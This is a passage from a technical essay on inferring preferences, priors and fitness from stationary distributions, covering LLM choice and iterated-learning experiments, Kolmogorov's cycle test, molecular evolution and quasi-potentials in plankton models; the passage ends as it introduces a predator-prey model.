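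In a later paper, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, the same three researchers (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) had Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. Using gambles deals with the objection that frequencies contain no information about risk. If a model values gambles by their expected utility and follows Luce's rule, the log density should change at a constant rate in any direction across the space of probabilities, and the slopes give the utilities of the three sums. Zhu and colleagues estimated the density without imposing this form.

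The researchers then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that predicted the density, and added or subtracted it while the model made other decisions, such as choosing between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Adding the pattern made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model take fewer. The recovered function was therefore somewhat relevant to choices outside the chain. A simpler measure, the sum the model said it would accept in place of each gamble, was also relevant, although steering with it gave less control overall.

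### Iterated learning

A related kind of chain recovers beliefs instead of preferences. In iterated learning, one learner sees some data, adopts a hypothesis and produces new data from it for the next learner, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, used this process to model how languages change between generations. They assumed that each learner picks a hypothesis at random with its posterior probability p(h|d), the probability it has after the data d. Under this assumption, they proved that the hypotheses end up distributed according to the learners' shared prior p(h), the probability they give to each hypothesis before seeing any data.

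To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis has the distribution p(h). Their data then have the distribution p(d) = Σ p(d|h)p(h), summing over hypotheses. The next learner samples from p(h|d), so their hypothesis has the distribution Σ p(h|d)p(d), summing over data, which is p(h) again, so the prior is stationary. Every learner uses the same prior, so its influence persists after the effect of the first learner's data has faded, which takes only a few learners.

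The proof fails if learners adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages, in which each learner hears one utterance about one object. Suppose the languages agree about half of the objects and speakers make errors 5% of the time. If learners sample, a prior of 60% for the first language leads to 60% of learners speaking it in the long run, and a prior of 90% leads to 90%. If learners always adopt the more probable language, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives about 95% for every prior between 50% and 95%, so an observer could infer which language the learners favour but not how strongly.

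Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the procedure to GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. To recover its prior about men's lifespans, for example, they told it a man's current age, asked how long he would live, and drew the next man's age at random between 1 and the answer. In another task, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. They then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias for the next round. The predictions clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as people's had in earlier experiments. Interpreted as a prior, this distribution would put most of its probability on coins that nearly always land on the same side.

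Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation. A model with no prior that just repeats the proportion it has seen would predict 30 heads in 100 after seeing 3 in 10. The simulated flips would still vary by chance, so the next round might show 4 heads, and the one after that 2. Once a round shows 0 or 10 heads, every later round shows the same number, which makes these extremes absorbing states. If θ is the predicted share of heads, the average of θ(1 − θ) falls by a tenth in each round, leaving only 28% after 12 rounds. Most of the movement to the extremes therefore happens within the length of Zhu and Griffiths's chains.

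The average number of heads does not change from round to round, so a chain that starts with 3 heads in 10 ends at all heads with probability 0.3. The final distribution depends entirely on the starting proportion. Cui and Yu used this dependence as a test, varying the starting data to see whether the long-run distribution changed. They tested six models at a temperature of 1, at which a model samples each word from its own probabilities. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the model that repeats proportions. Two of Anthropic's models, claude-3-5-sonnet and claude-3-haiku, gave distributions centred on one half from every start, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct consistently gave a distribution skewed towards few heads.

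A chain whose final distribution depends on its start is not sampling from a prior, but the results for gpt-4o show that independence from the start doesn't prove that a chain is. Its chains ended at all heads from every start, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so removed one of the two absorbing states. Cui and Yu did not take this as evidence that gpt-4o had a prior that coins always land heads. The lifespan task gave more encouraging results. A model that chose the lifespan making the observed age most likely would predict that every man is about to die. None of the six models did this, and each gave similar distributions from different starts.

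In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) did without the chain. They read a model's probability for each possible answer and subtracted the effect of the evidence in the prompt. In one experiment they gave small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 alphabet shifts had encoded them. The strings favoured no shift, so any consistent preference had to come from the model, and each model had its own. This method avoids absorbing states, but for a more ordinary question the researcher has to specify how strongly the prompt supports each answer. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a summary of the model's behaviour, not as something stored inside it.

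An experimenter who runs a chain can learn more from its individual steps than from where it ends up. Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, asked over 1,200 people to fill in missing links in networks of friends or places, and made better use of the data by fitting a prior to every pair of evidence and response instead of only the late responses. For some subjects, the individual steps are essential because the long-run frequencies are misleading.

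### Three options in a circle

Suppose that a chain on A, B and C moves to the next option with probability 0.9 and back to the previous one with probability 0.1, with A following C. It spends a third of its time at each option. So does an indifferent subject, who moves in each direction with probability 0.5. Taking the logarithm of the frequencies as utility therefore gives all three options the same utility in both cases.

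A subject in the choice experiment can produce this pattern by picking B over A, C over B, and A over C, each nine times in ten. These preferences are intransitive. They form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no ranking fits them. The subject also keeps the current option on half of the trials, which slows the chain without changing the frequencies.

The two subjects differ in their probability current. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior*, give its size on a ring of N states as the difference between the forward and backward rates, divided by N. The current is zero for the indifferent subject and 0.27 for the other. In a model fitted to the behaviour of mice, they also found that all five behavioural modes, such as grooming and social engagement, violated detailed balance. Intransitive preferences need not be the cause, because animals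 perform many actions in a regular order, which is enough to produce a current.

Andrey Kolmogorov's cycle test detects such currents from the transition probabilities alone. Under detailed balance, the probability of moving from x to y divided by the probability of moving back equals p(y)/p(x), or exp(U(y) − U(x)). Around any closed loop, the utilities cancel, so the product of these ratios must be 1. For the options with weights 1, 2 and 4, the loop from A to B to C and back to A has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/90, and the reverse loop has the same probability, 2/5 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/90. For the circular chain, the ratio is 0.9³/0.1³ = 729. A utility function would have to rise by ln 9, about 2.2, at each of the three steps and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

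Transitive preferences can also fail the test. Suppose a subject picks B over A, C over B, and C over A, again nine times in ten each. These choices fit the ranking C, B, A, but under Luce's rule the odds of picking C over A should be 81 to 1, and they are only 9 to 1. The ratio around the loop is therefore 9 instead of 1. With equally likely offers, the subject holds A, B and C for about 5%, 13% and 82% of the time. These frequencies give the right ranking, but their logarithms don't predict the odds in each pair.

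A chain can also pass the test because the experimenter never offered choices that form a loop. Virtamo's *Time reversal* proves that a chain always satisfies detailed balance if its possible moves form a tree, a network without loops. Suppose the experimenter offers the intransitive subject only A against B and B against C. The long-run frequencies of A, B and C are then in the ratio 1 to 9 to 81, and C looks far better than A, although the subject would choose A over C nine times in ten. If the experimenter offers every pair, checking every group of three options is enough.

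Philosophers and economists usually object to intransitive preferences with the money pump. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean offers three contracts, and the candidate's preferences among them form a loop. The candidate pays the dean $20 for each swap to a preferred contract, and after three swaps has the original contract again and $60 less. One objection is that a candidate with foresight would see where the trades lead and refuse them, but *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump intended to work even on agents with foresight. In a choice chain, a subject that sees only the current pair can't use foresight, as in the experiment with Gemma, where the prompts left out all earlier choices.

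Suppose a trader charges the circular chooser $20 for every forward move and pays it $20 for every backward move, and that these payments don't affect its choices. On average, the chooser loses $16 per move, while an indifferent chooser breaks even.

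## Molecular evolution: reading fitness from how often variants occur

Natural selection, the standard example of optimization without an optimizer, can work much like a chain of choices. When mutations in a gene are rare enough, the whole population usually carries the same variant. If a mutation gives one individual a different variant, its descendants usually die out, but occasionally they replace everyone else, an event called fixation. The population then keeps the new variant until another mutant succeeds. Each mutation is like an offer from the experimenter in the choice chains, with fixation corresponding to acceptance and extinction to rejection.

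Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, calculated the share of time a population spends with each variant in the long run. Apart from a correction for mutation, this share is proportional to the variant's fitness raised to a power set by population size. Fitness here means the relative number of offspring a variant's carriers can expect. Other researchers had reached similar results independently, as McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014) recount in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*.

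### From fixation probabilities to long-run shares

The derivation is easiest in a model by Patrick Moran of a haploid population, in which each individual has one copy of every gene. At each step one of the N individuals reproduces, with fitter ones more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. (Biologists call the element of chance "genetic drift", but in the terms used for the lake it is noise.) If a single mutant is r times as fit as everyone else, its descendants take over with probability

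φ(r) = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N).

For a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage, this probability is 1/N.

Let μ(i→j) be the rate at which an individual with variant i mutates to j. A population with variant i then switches to j at rate N·μ(i→j)·φ(f_j/f_i), where f_i and f_j are the two fitnesses. To compare this with the rate of switching back, we need the ratio of the two fixation probabilities, which simplifies to a power:

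φ(r)/φ(1/r) = r^(N−1).

Now let m(i) be the share of time the population would spend with variant i if all variants were equally fit, and assume that mutation alone satisfies detailed balance, so m(i)μ(i→j) = m(j)μ(j→i). Switches from i to j are then as frequent as switches back when

p(i) ∝ m(i)·f_i^(N−1).

These shares are therefore the stationary distribution. The fitness ratios cancel around any closed loop, so the process passes Kolmogorov's cycle test. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012) also proved a converse in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*. If detailed balance holds for all fitness values, the ratio of fixation probabilities for a step from i to k must equal the product of the ratios for i to j and j to k, and only a power of r has this property.

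The exponent, ν, depends on how the population reproduces. In the Wright-Fisher model, a new generation replaces the old one all at once, and each new individual draws a parent at random, with fitter parents more likely. Chance has half as much effect per generation as in Moran's model, so the exponent is twice as large. The table also includes diploid populations, whose members have two copies of each gene. For these populations, f is the fitness of an individual with two copies of the variant, and the effects of the copies multiply.

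| Model | Exponent ν | Odds for a variant 0.1% fitter, N = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Moran, haploid | N − 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Wright-Fisher, haploid | 2(N − 1) | 7.4 to 1 |
| Wright-Fisher, diploid | 2N − 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

The result is exact for Moran's model and approximate for the other two. For the haploid Wright-Fisher model, Manhart and colleagues calculated that the exponent stays within 5% of 2(N − 1) even when one variant is ten times as fit as the other.

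In the haploid Wright-Fisher example, the exponent is 2,000 and 1.001^2000 is about 7.4, so the population has the better variant 88% of the time. A single better mutant takes over about 1 time in 430, and a single worse one about 1 time in 3,200. The population still switches to the worse variant exactly as often as to the better one, because it spends 7.4 times as long with the better variant and worse mutants therefore have more chances to take over.

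### Mutation as the baseline

The example assumed that mutations in the two directions were equally common. If mutations to the worse variant are ten times as common as the reverse, the odds fall to 0.74 to 1, and the population has the worse variant most of the time. An observer who overlooked this bias would conclude that the worse variant was about 0.015% fitter. To recover the right answer, the observer has to divide the observed shares by the shares that mutation alone would produce:

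ln f_i = (1/ν)·ln(p(i)/m(i)) + constant.

This is the Boltzmann form from the lake example, with ln f as the utility, 1/ν as the strength of the noise, and the mutation-only distribution m as the reference measure. As in the track example, the zero point is arbitrary, and setting the unit requires knowing the strength of the noise, which here means knowing the population size. The next table gives the odds for the better variant at three population sizes.

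| Population size | No mutation bias | Tenfold bias towards the worse variant |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.12 to 1 |
| 1,001 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 10,001 | 480 million to 1 | 48 million to 1 |

With the tenfold bias, the better variant is more common only in populations above about 1,150. Real biases can be larger. In influenza, some types of mutation occur more than 50 times as often as others, according to *Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence*. That study divides the number of times each mutation has arisen and survived by the number expected without selection.

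The baseline must also include how many genetic sequences produce the same result. Wilke and Drummond, in *Population genetics of translational robustness*, modelled a protein with L positions, n of which tolerate errors. Tolerance raises fitness w because cells sometimes make mistakes when they build the protein, and misfolded copies are costly. Mutations that make a position tolerant are α times as likely as the reverse, where α is small. The share of time with n tolerant positions is then proportional to

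C(L,n)·α^n·w_n^(2N−2),

where C(L,n) is the number of ways to choose the n positions. With 100 positions, there is only one way to make all of them tolerant, but about 10²⁹ ways to make half of them tolerant. If cells hardly use the protein, tolerance has almost no effect on fitness, and the average number of tolerant positions settles at αL/(1 + α), or about 9 in 100 if α is 0.1.

Evolution under these rules can lower fitness. A population that starts with the better of two variants will sometimes lose it by chance, so its expected log fitness falls towards the long-run average. The quantity that never falls is "free fitness", which Yoh Iwasa described in 1988. If p(i) is now the probability that the population has variant i at a given moment, free fitness is

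Σ p(i)·[ν ln f_i − ln(p(i)/m(i))].

The second term penalizes departures from the distribution that mutation alone would produce. Free fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed, but it depends on the probabilities of all the variants rather than on the population's current variant.

Fitness also differs from the utilities of the ball's three holes because it sometimes has to account for gambles. In models by John Gillespie, variants can differ in both the average and the variance of their number of offspring. Fitness is then the average minus 1/N times the variance, where N is the population size. In a population of 1,000, raising the variance by 1 lowers fitness as much as reducing the average by 0.001. But these gambles are over numbers of offspring, so they can't be used to compare a variant with a lottery between two others.

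### Estimating fitness from living species

Biologists can't watch a gene evolve for millions of years, so they compare its versions in many species. Proteins are chains built from 20 kinds of amino acid. In 1998, Aaron Halpern and William Bruno introduced a model that gives each amino acid its own fitness at each position in the chain. According to *Detecting consistent patterns of directional adaptation using differential selection codon models*, earlier models had treated all amino acid changes alike.

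The model uses long-run frequencies and mutation rates to work out how often a mutation from u to v reaches fixation. André (2025) gives the formula in *Accurate prediction of substitution rates at protein sites with a mutation-selection model*. Relative to a neutral mutation, the probability is

ln x/(1 − 1/x), where x = p(v)μ(v→u)/(p(u)μ(u→v)).

In the example with the tenfold bias, x for a mutation to the better variant is 0.74 × 10 = 7.4, and the formula gives 2.3. A neutral mutant takes over once in 1,001 attempts, and 1,001 / 2.3 is about 435, which agrees with the figure of once in 430.

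Related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same gene, so their sequences are not independent samples from a stationary distribution. Most studies therefore fit the model along an evolutionary tree. In *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals*, Latrille, Joseph and colleagues (2024) did this for 14,509 genes in 87 mammals. They then tested the estimates on 28 populations of horses, cattle, goats, sheep, monkeys and people, whose genera they had left out of the fitting. Harmful variants tend to stay rare within a population, so how common a variant is there provides separate evidence about its fitness.

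In the living populations, 90–97% of the mutations that the model classed as harmful were harmful. Fewer of its predictions of benefit were correct, about 70% in people and about 20% in sheep. The model classed about 1% of possible amino-acid changes as beneficial, but these made up 10–13% of the changes that had become fixed in the six lineages. Latrille and colleagues interpret these beneficial changes mainly as repairs, which restore a better amino acid lost by chance in an ancestor. They estimate that repairs account for 15–45% of beneficial mutations in 24 of the 28 populations.

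That estimate is sensitive to the mutation baseline. When Latrille and colleagues excluded mutations at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C comes before G and mutations are unusually frequent, the average share of repairs fell from 30% to 14%. The model also assumes constant population size and leaves out epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on other mutations. A whole sequence can still have a fixed fitness under epistasis, but adding up separate scores for each position won't recover it.

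Pavinato and Hey (2026), in *Estimating the evolutionary fitness of specific synonymous codon changes*, tested the relation in the other direction. Codons are three-letter DNA sequences, and several can code for the same amino acid. Using 197 fruit fly genomes from Zambia, they estimated the fitness of each codon from how widespread new variants were in the population, without using the overall frequencies of codons, which they then predicted. Predictions based on mutation alone had the wrong bias, because mutation favours codons ending in A or T, while the common ones mostly end in G or C. With selection included, the predictions correlated strongly with the real frequencies but were too extreme. For a gene of average activity, the predictions fitted codon use best when they multiplied the fitness differences by about 0.63. The estimated differences may be too large, or the flies' codon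 frequencies may not have reached their long-run values.

### When there is no fixed fitness to recover

The assumption of rare mutations is also doubtful for fruit flies. McCandlish and Stoltzfus give a rule of thumb that the assumption holds in a diploid population when 8N²u ≪ 1, where u is the mutation rate of the gene or site. They report that fruit flies violate it even over stretches of a few DNA letters. When mutations are not rare, several variants compete at once, and the state of the system is the whole population's make-up. *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (2022) constructs a model of this kind that still satisfies detailed balance, with one factor for breeding and mutation and another for selection. Earlier models that combined several genes, recombination and arbitrary selection did not satisfy detailed balance.

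The formula can also misestimate fitness when the environment changes. In the earlier haploid population of 1,001 with no mutation bias, variant A might be 0.1% fitter than B for three quarters of the time and 0.1% less fit for the rest. If each period is long enough for the shares to settle, the population has A 69% of the time. The formula then gives A an advantage of 0.04%, although its average advantage is 0.05%. In a population of 10,001, the currently fitter variant is almost always present, so A's share is 75% and its inferred advantage falls to 0.0055%. At that size, the shares reflect how long each environment lasts and almost nothing about how strongly it selects.

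Counting switches between A and B wouldn't reveal the mistake, because with only two variants the switches in each direction always balance. If the observer also records the environment, the circulation appears as a cycle in which the environment changes, B replaces A, the environment changes back, and A replaces B. If the environment never settles into a repeating pattern, there may be no stationary distribution.

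Rapid change can even make strong selection look like no selection. Latrille and colleagues give the example of a position on a protein's surface that a virus targets. Only water-attracting amino acids work there, but a change from one to another can help the animal escape infection. Over time, different species acquire most of the workable amino acids, so the model assigns them equal fitness. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, argue that environmental change commonly hides selection in a similar way. Using measurements from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, they found that roughly 1% of amino-acid changes were beneficial, enough for such changes to dominate evolution in a constant environment. They propose that the environment often changes before these mutations can spread, and that many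 then become harmful.

Some newer models, such as the one in *Inferring the number and position of changes in selective regime*, let fitness differ between branches of the evolutionary tree. This can help if fitness changes occasionally, but it leaves less data for estimating each branch's fitness function.

Fitness can also depend on what other members of the population do. Suppose that tall plants shade short ones and replace them whenever the two grow together, but that a field of only tall plants produces less seed than a field of only short ones, because tall plants put more energy into their stems. The long-run shares rank tall above short. This ranking correctly predicts which variant wins in a mixed field, but not which reproduces better when grown alone. With three variants, the contests can form a rock-paper-scissors loop, like the intransitive subject's choices.

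In other cases neither variant wins. If plants can't fertilize others of their own mating type, the rarer of two types has more potential mates and becomes more common. Each type has a large advantage when it is rare, but the population stays near an even mixture, so an observer might conclude that the types are always equally fit. The observer could treat the proportion of each type as the state and look for peaks in its stationary distribution. Harper and Fryer (2018), in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations*, studied such peaks in a Moran model with mutation and found that their stability depends on population size, mutation rate and the strength of selection.

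## Plankton with two stable states: the quasi-potential

The lake model has a potential because it has only one variable. With two variables, the state can also move in loops, and then the drift usually has no potential. Nolting and Abbott's second example, a plankton model, is such a system, and they ranked its two stable states with the quasi-potential.

### One histogram, many drifts

The stirred bowl of syrup is the simplest case. For a ball at position (x, y), the drift is

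dx/dt = −x − ωy
dy/dt = −y + ωx,

where the first term in each line is the pull towards the middle and ω is the speed of stirring. If the noise has strength σ in both directions, the stationary density is

p(x, y) ∝ exp(−(x² + y²)/σ²)

for every ω, so the histogram does not reveal the stirring.

The stirring does affect the histogram when the bowl is tilted. Suppose the tilt adds 1 to dx/dt. In the unstirred bowl, the centre of the histogram moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0). At ω = 1 it moves to (0.5, 0.5), and at ω = 3 it moves only to (0.1, 0.3). An observer who recovered the utility −(x² + y²)/2 from the original histogram and added x to account for the tilt would predict (1, 0) in all three cases. To predict the other two correctly, the observer would also need ω, which could be measured from a film of the ball.

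The same freedom exists in every system with more than one variable. Write f for the drift, J for the probability current at each point, and ∇ for the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. For equally strong noise in all directions, the formula for the flow of probability in the lake becomes

f = (σ²/2)∇ln p + J/p.

In the long run the current cannot pile up or drain away anywhere. On a line with closed ends, this leaves only J = 0, which is why p and σ were enough to recover the lake's drift. In two dimensions the current can run in closed loops of any shape and speed, so infinitely many drifts have the same stationary distribution. *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (Ma, Chen and Fox, 2015) shows that every process without jumps that has a given stationary distribution corresponds to a choice of noise and of an antisymmetric matrix (one whose entries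 change sign when rows and columns swap places), which can vary from state to state. Such a matrix has no free entries when there is one variable, one free entry when there are two variables, and 45 when there are ten. Ma and colleagues wanted this freedom because they were designing sampling programs, which can reach their target distribution sooner with a well-chosen circulation.

Circulation can even separate the peak of the histogram from the attractor. An example of our own, with σ = 1, is the drift

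dx/dt = 0.5 − x − y²
dy/dt = −y + xy.

Its stationary density is the same as the bowl's, with the peak at (0, 0), but without noise the system ends at (0.5, 0) from every starting point. From the peak to the attractor, it moves towards states of lower density, so −ln p is not a Lyapunov function here. Nolting and Abbott decided against using −(σ²/2) ln p to measure stability for this reason and because it changes with the noise strength. Both problems disappear in the limit of weak noise.

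### The cost of moving against the drift

Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out the theory of that limit around 1970. It starts from the probability of a single path. In a short time Δt the drift moves the state by fΔt. If the state actually moves at velocity v, the noise must have supplied the difference, (v − f)Δt. The noise in each variable has a normal distribution with variance σ²Δt, so the probability of such a step is proportional to exp(−|v − f|²Δt/(2σ²)). The noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next, so the probabilities of successive steps multiply. A whole path therefore has a probability of roughly exp(−2S/σ²), where

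S = ¼∫|v − f|² dt

is the cost of the path. Moving with the drift costs nothing. (Freidlin and Wentzell's own definition has ½ in place of ¼. Nolting and Abbott halve the result so that it equals the ordinary potential in a gradient system.)

When the noise is weak, a small difference in action (a measure of how far a path departs from the drift) makes a very large difference in probability, so nearly all transitions between two states stay close to the path of least action. Take a single variable x with drift −x, whose potential is x²/2. By a formula in Yan (2026), *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, the least action needed to get from 0 to 1 is 0.79 in half a time unit, 0.58 in one time unit and 0.50 with no time limit. The last figure equals the potential at x = 1.

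The quasi-potential V(x) is the lowest cost of reaching x from the attractor, over all paths and all durations. As the noise weakens, −(σ²/2) ln p(x) approaches V(x), apart from a constant.

To get an equation for V, consider the last step of a cheapest path. If the state arrives at x with velocity v, it was at x − vΔt a moment before. V(x) is therefore the smallest value, over all v, of V(x − vΔt) + ¼|v − f|²Δt. For small Δt, the first term is V(x) − (v·∇V)Δt, where the dot product v·∇V is the rate at which V rises along v. Subtracting V(x) and dividing by Δt leaves the condition that the smallest value of

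¼|v − f|² − v·∇V

is zero. The smallest value occurs at v = f + 2∇V, and putting this back in gives the Hamilton-Jacobi equation,

|∇V|² + f·∇V = 0.

We can split the drift into the downhill slope of V and a remainder g, so that f = −∇V + g. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation then reduces to g·∇V = 0, so g is at right angles to the slope and carries the state along the contours of V. In the bowl, V is (x² + y²)/2 and g is the stirring. The least-action path outwards has velocity f + 2∇V = ∇V + g, so noise has to reverse the downhill part of the drift but not the circulation. A ball that spirals inwards anticlockwise therefore also spirals outwards anticlockwise, so its path out is not its descent in reverse, which would turn clockwise.

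The equation also proves that V never rises along the noiseless motion. Without noise the velocity is f, so

dV/dt = f·∇V = −|∇V|² ≤ 0,

and V falls wherever it has a slope. V is therefore a Lyapunov function. The definition alone shows that V cannot rise, even at places where it has no well-defined slope, because once noise has brought the system to a state, the drift carries it onwards at no further cost. The ball on the track had many Lyapunov functions that ranked its two holes differently. The quasi-potential doesn't have this problem, since only one number can be the lowest cost.

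Brackston, Wynn and Stumpf (2018), in *Construction of quasi-potentials for stochastic dynamical systems*, give a short argument in the other direction. Suppose someone has found a function V and a remainder g, at right angles to its slope, that together make up the drift. Completing the square then turns the cost of any path into

S = V(end) − V(start) + ¼∫|v − ∇V − g|² dt.

The integral is never negative, so no path has an action smaller than the rise in V, and a path with velocity ∇V + g has an action equal to that rise. An observer who knows the drift can therefore find V without waiting for a rare event. Lin, Li and Ren (2020), in *A Data Driven Method for Computing Quasipotentials*, trained neural networks to find such a split of the drift from 2,000 noiseless trajectories. In a three-variable system with a known quasi-potential, the typical error was about 0.4%.

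The terms of V don't always correspond to influences in the system. In a three-variable example from Brackston and colleagues, the first two variables have no direct effect on each other, but V contains their product because both interact with the third. Someone who read V as a utility function might wrongly conclude that this combination is valued for its own sake.

### The plankton model

Let R be the density of phytoplankton, which are microscopic plants, and C the density of the zooplankton that eat them. With Nolting and Abbott's parameter values, the drift is

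dR/dt = 1.54R(1 − R/10.14) − R²C/(1 + R²)
dC/dt = 0.476R²C/(1 + R²) − 0.1125C².

On their own, the phytoplankton would multiply until their density reached 10.14. The term with R²/(1 + R²) represents grazing, which is slight when phytoplankton are scarce and levels off when they are plentiful. The last term is the death rate of zooplankton, which rises steeply as they become crowded.

This system can't have a potential. A potential would require extra zooplankton to change the growth of phytoplankton by exactly as much as extra phytoplankton change the growth of zooplankton. But extra zooplankton reduce phytoplankton growth, while extra phytoplankton increase zooplankton growth, so the two effects have opposite signs in every state where both species are present.

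The model has two stable states, A and B, and a saddle between them at R = 4.201 and C = 4.004. The quasi-potential measured from A gives only half of the comparison. Once noise has pushed the system over the saddle, it runs down to B at no cost, so B seems to be exactly as high as the saddle. Nolting and Abbott therefore calculated a second quasi-potential from B and raised it until the two agreed at the saddle. Getting from A to the saddle costs 0.007, and getting there from B costs 0.001, so B is 0.006 higher than A. (With three or more attractors, the costs of all the possible routes between them matter.)

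| Measure | State A | State B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densities (R, C) | 1.405, 2.808 | 4.904, 4.062 | – |
| Rate at which the slowest disturbance fades | 0.047 | 0.093 | B |
| Distance to the saddle | 3.04 | 0.71 | A |
| Cost of reaching the saddle | 0.007 | 0.001 | A |
| Quasi-potential (lower is better) | 0 | 0.006 | A |

By the usual test, B is more stable, because small disturbances fade twice as fast there as near A, where they die away in slow oscillations with a period of about 14 time units. But when Nolting and Abbott simulated the system with σ = 0.05 for both species, it spent 87% of its time in A's basin. They also pointed out that B's quasi-potential, 0.006, is much closer to the unstable saddle's than to A's, so grouping A and B as "stable" states hides the more important difference, which is between A and B.

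### Noise that is too strong for the formula

A is the more likely state in both the simulation and the quasi-potential calculation, but its lead is smaller in the simulation. At σ = 0.05, the weak-noise formula makes the density at A exp(2 × 0.006/0.0025), or about 120, times the density at B. If the two hollows were equally wide, the system would spend over 99% of its time in A. An observer who worked backwards from the simulated 87% would put B's quasi-potential only 0.0024 above A's, instead of 0.006.

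Part of the discrepancy may come from the widths of the hollows, which the formula leaves out, but the noise is also too strong. By the rule of thumb from the lake, σ² is small enough for A, where twice the barrier is 0.014, but not for B, where twice the barrier is only 0.002. B's barrier multiplies the average wait there by only about e^0.8, or 2.2. But when Nolting and Abbott ran 500 simulations from A at each of several noise levels, the average times to leave closely matched the weak-noise formula.

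Weaker noise would make the formula accurate, but the plankton would switch too rarely for anyone to measure the frequencies, even in a simulation. At σ = 0.02, twice B's barrier is five times σ², and the exponential factor in the wait at A is e³⁵, more than 10¹⁵. In practice, an observer has to fit a model of the drift and calculate V from it. Nolting and Abbott's program did the calculation in under ten minutes on an ordinary computer by working outwards from each attractor over a grid of states. Yan considers grids practical for only two or three variables. For larger systems, other methods find the path of least action between two chosen states, but they can settle on a path that has the least action only among nearby paths.

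Yan simulated the same model with the noise in the phytoplankton doubled to 0.1 and the noise in the zooplankton left at 0.05, and found that it spent a little over 64% of its time near A. Because the noise levels differ, this does not contradict the 87%. Yan acknowledges that these levels are outside the weak-noise range and treats the result as evidence of which state is harder to leave, but not of how much harder.

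### What the quasi-potential depends on

Yan's simulation also changed the quasi-potential itself. Doubling the noise in one variable quarters the work needed to push it against the drift. The barriers in Yan's version must therefore be between a quarter and all of the height of Nolting and Abbott's, depending on how much of the work along the least-work path goes into pushing phytoplankton. Doubling the noise for one species changes the shape of V, whereas doubling it for both would only scale V down by a constant factor.

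Such a change can reverse a ranking even if the noise is the same at every state. Imagine a steep-sided, L-shaped valley with A at the end of one arm, B at the end of the other and the saddle at the corner. Leaving A means climbing 2 units eastwards and leaving B means climbing 1 unit southwards, so the system spends more time at A under weak noise. If the amplitude of the east-west noise doubles, the effective height of the climb out of A falls to 0.5 while the climb out of B stays at 1, and B becomes the more common state. The landscape hasn't changed, so an observer who took V as the system's utility function would have to conclude that stronger east-west noise had changed the system's preferences.

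The probability of a switch also depends on the kind of noise. Plankton are born and die one at a time, and in models that count individuals, rapid changes are more likely than the formula for S implies. Yan shows that replacing these separate births and deaths with smooth noise can make the estimated probability of a rare switch wrong by an exponentially large factor.

Circulation can lower a barrier without leaving any sign at the attractors. Yan illustrates this with a version of a model by Robert Maier and Daniel Stein, which has stable states at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle at (0, 0). A parameter β controls the circulation. It doesn't affect the positions of these three points or the drift along the straight line through them, so the barrier along that line is always 0.25. Up to β = 3, the easiest path out of either state follows the line. Above 3, the easiest path curves to one side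 of the line, or to the other side in mirror image, and its barrier is lower than 0.25. For β between 0 and 3, the easiest paths out and back follow the same line even though the system violates detailed balance, so seeing a system leave and return along the same path doesn't show that it has a potential.

V can have a crease where two different paths to the same state require equally little push from the noise, just as a map of travel times has a crease where two roads from town take equally long. The slope of V jumps at the crease, so the drift can't be split there into a downhill part and a circulating part. Mou, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Quasi-Potential of Stationary and Quasi-Stationary Densities*, proved that such places are exceptional under fairly general conditions. They showed that within the basin of a single attractor, −(σ²/2) ln p converges to a continuous V as the noise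 weakens, provided that an arbitrarily small total push from the noise can carry the system between any two states of the attractor. Earlier results on smoothness covered only attractors consisting of one resting state to which small disturbances decay exponentially. Mou and colleagues extended them to smooth attractors that pull in nearby states quickly enough, such as many stable cycles. Although V generally isn't smooth everywhere in these cases, it is smooth around the attractor, and its creases elsewhere never fill a whole region.

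Large shocks are a more serious limit, because the theory assumes that noise moves the system by many small pushes. A storm that washes away half the zooplankton moves the state in a single jump, perhaps into the other basin without climbing out of the first. Nolting and Abbott note that V can still describe what happens after such a jump, but not how often the system will be in each state. If a new species arrives and changes who eats whom, the drift changes and the old V no longer applies.

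### A cycle at the bottom of a trough

Nolting and Abbott's third example has no stable resting state. Predators C eat prey R according to

dR/dt = 1.5R(1 − R/45) − 5RC/(18 + R)
dC/dt = 10RC/(18 + R) − 4C.

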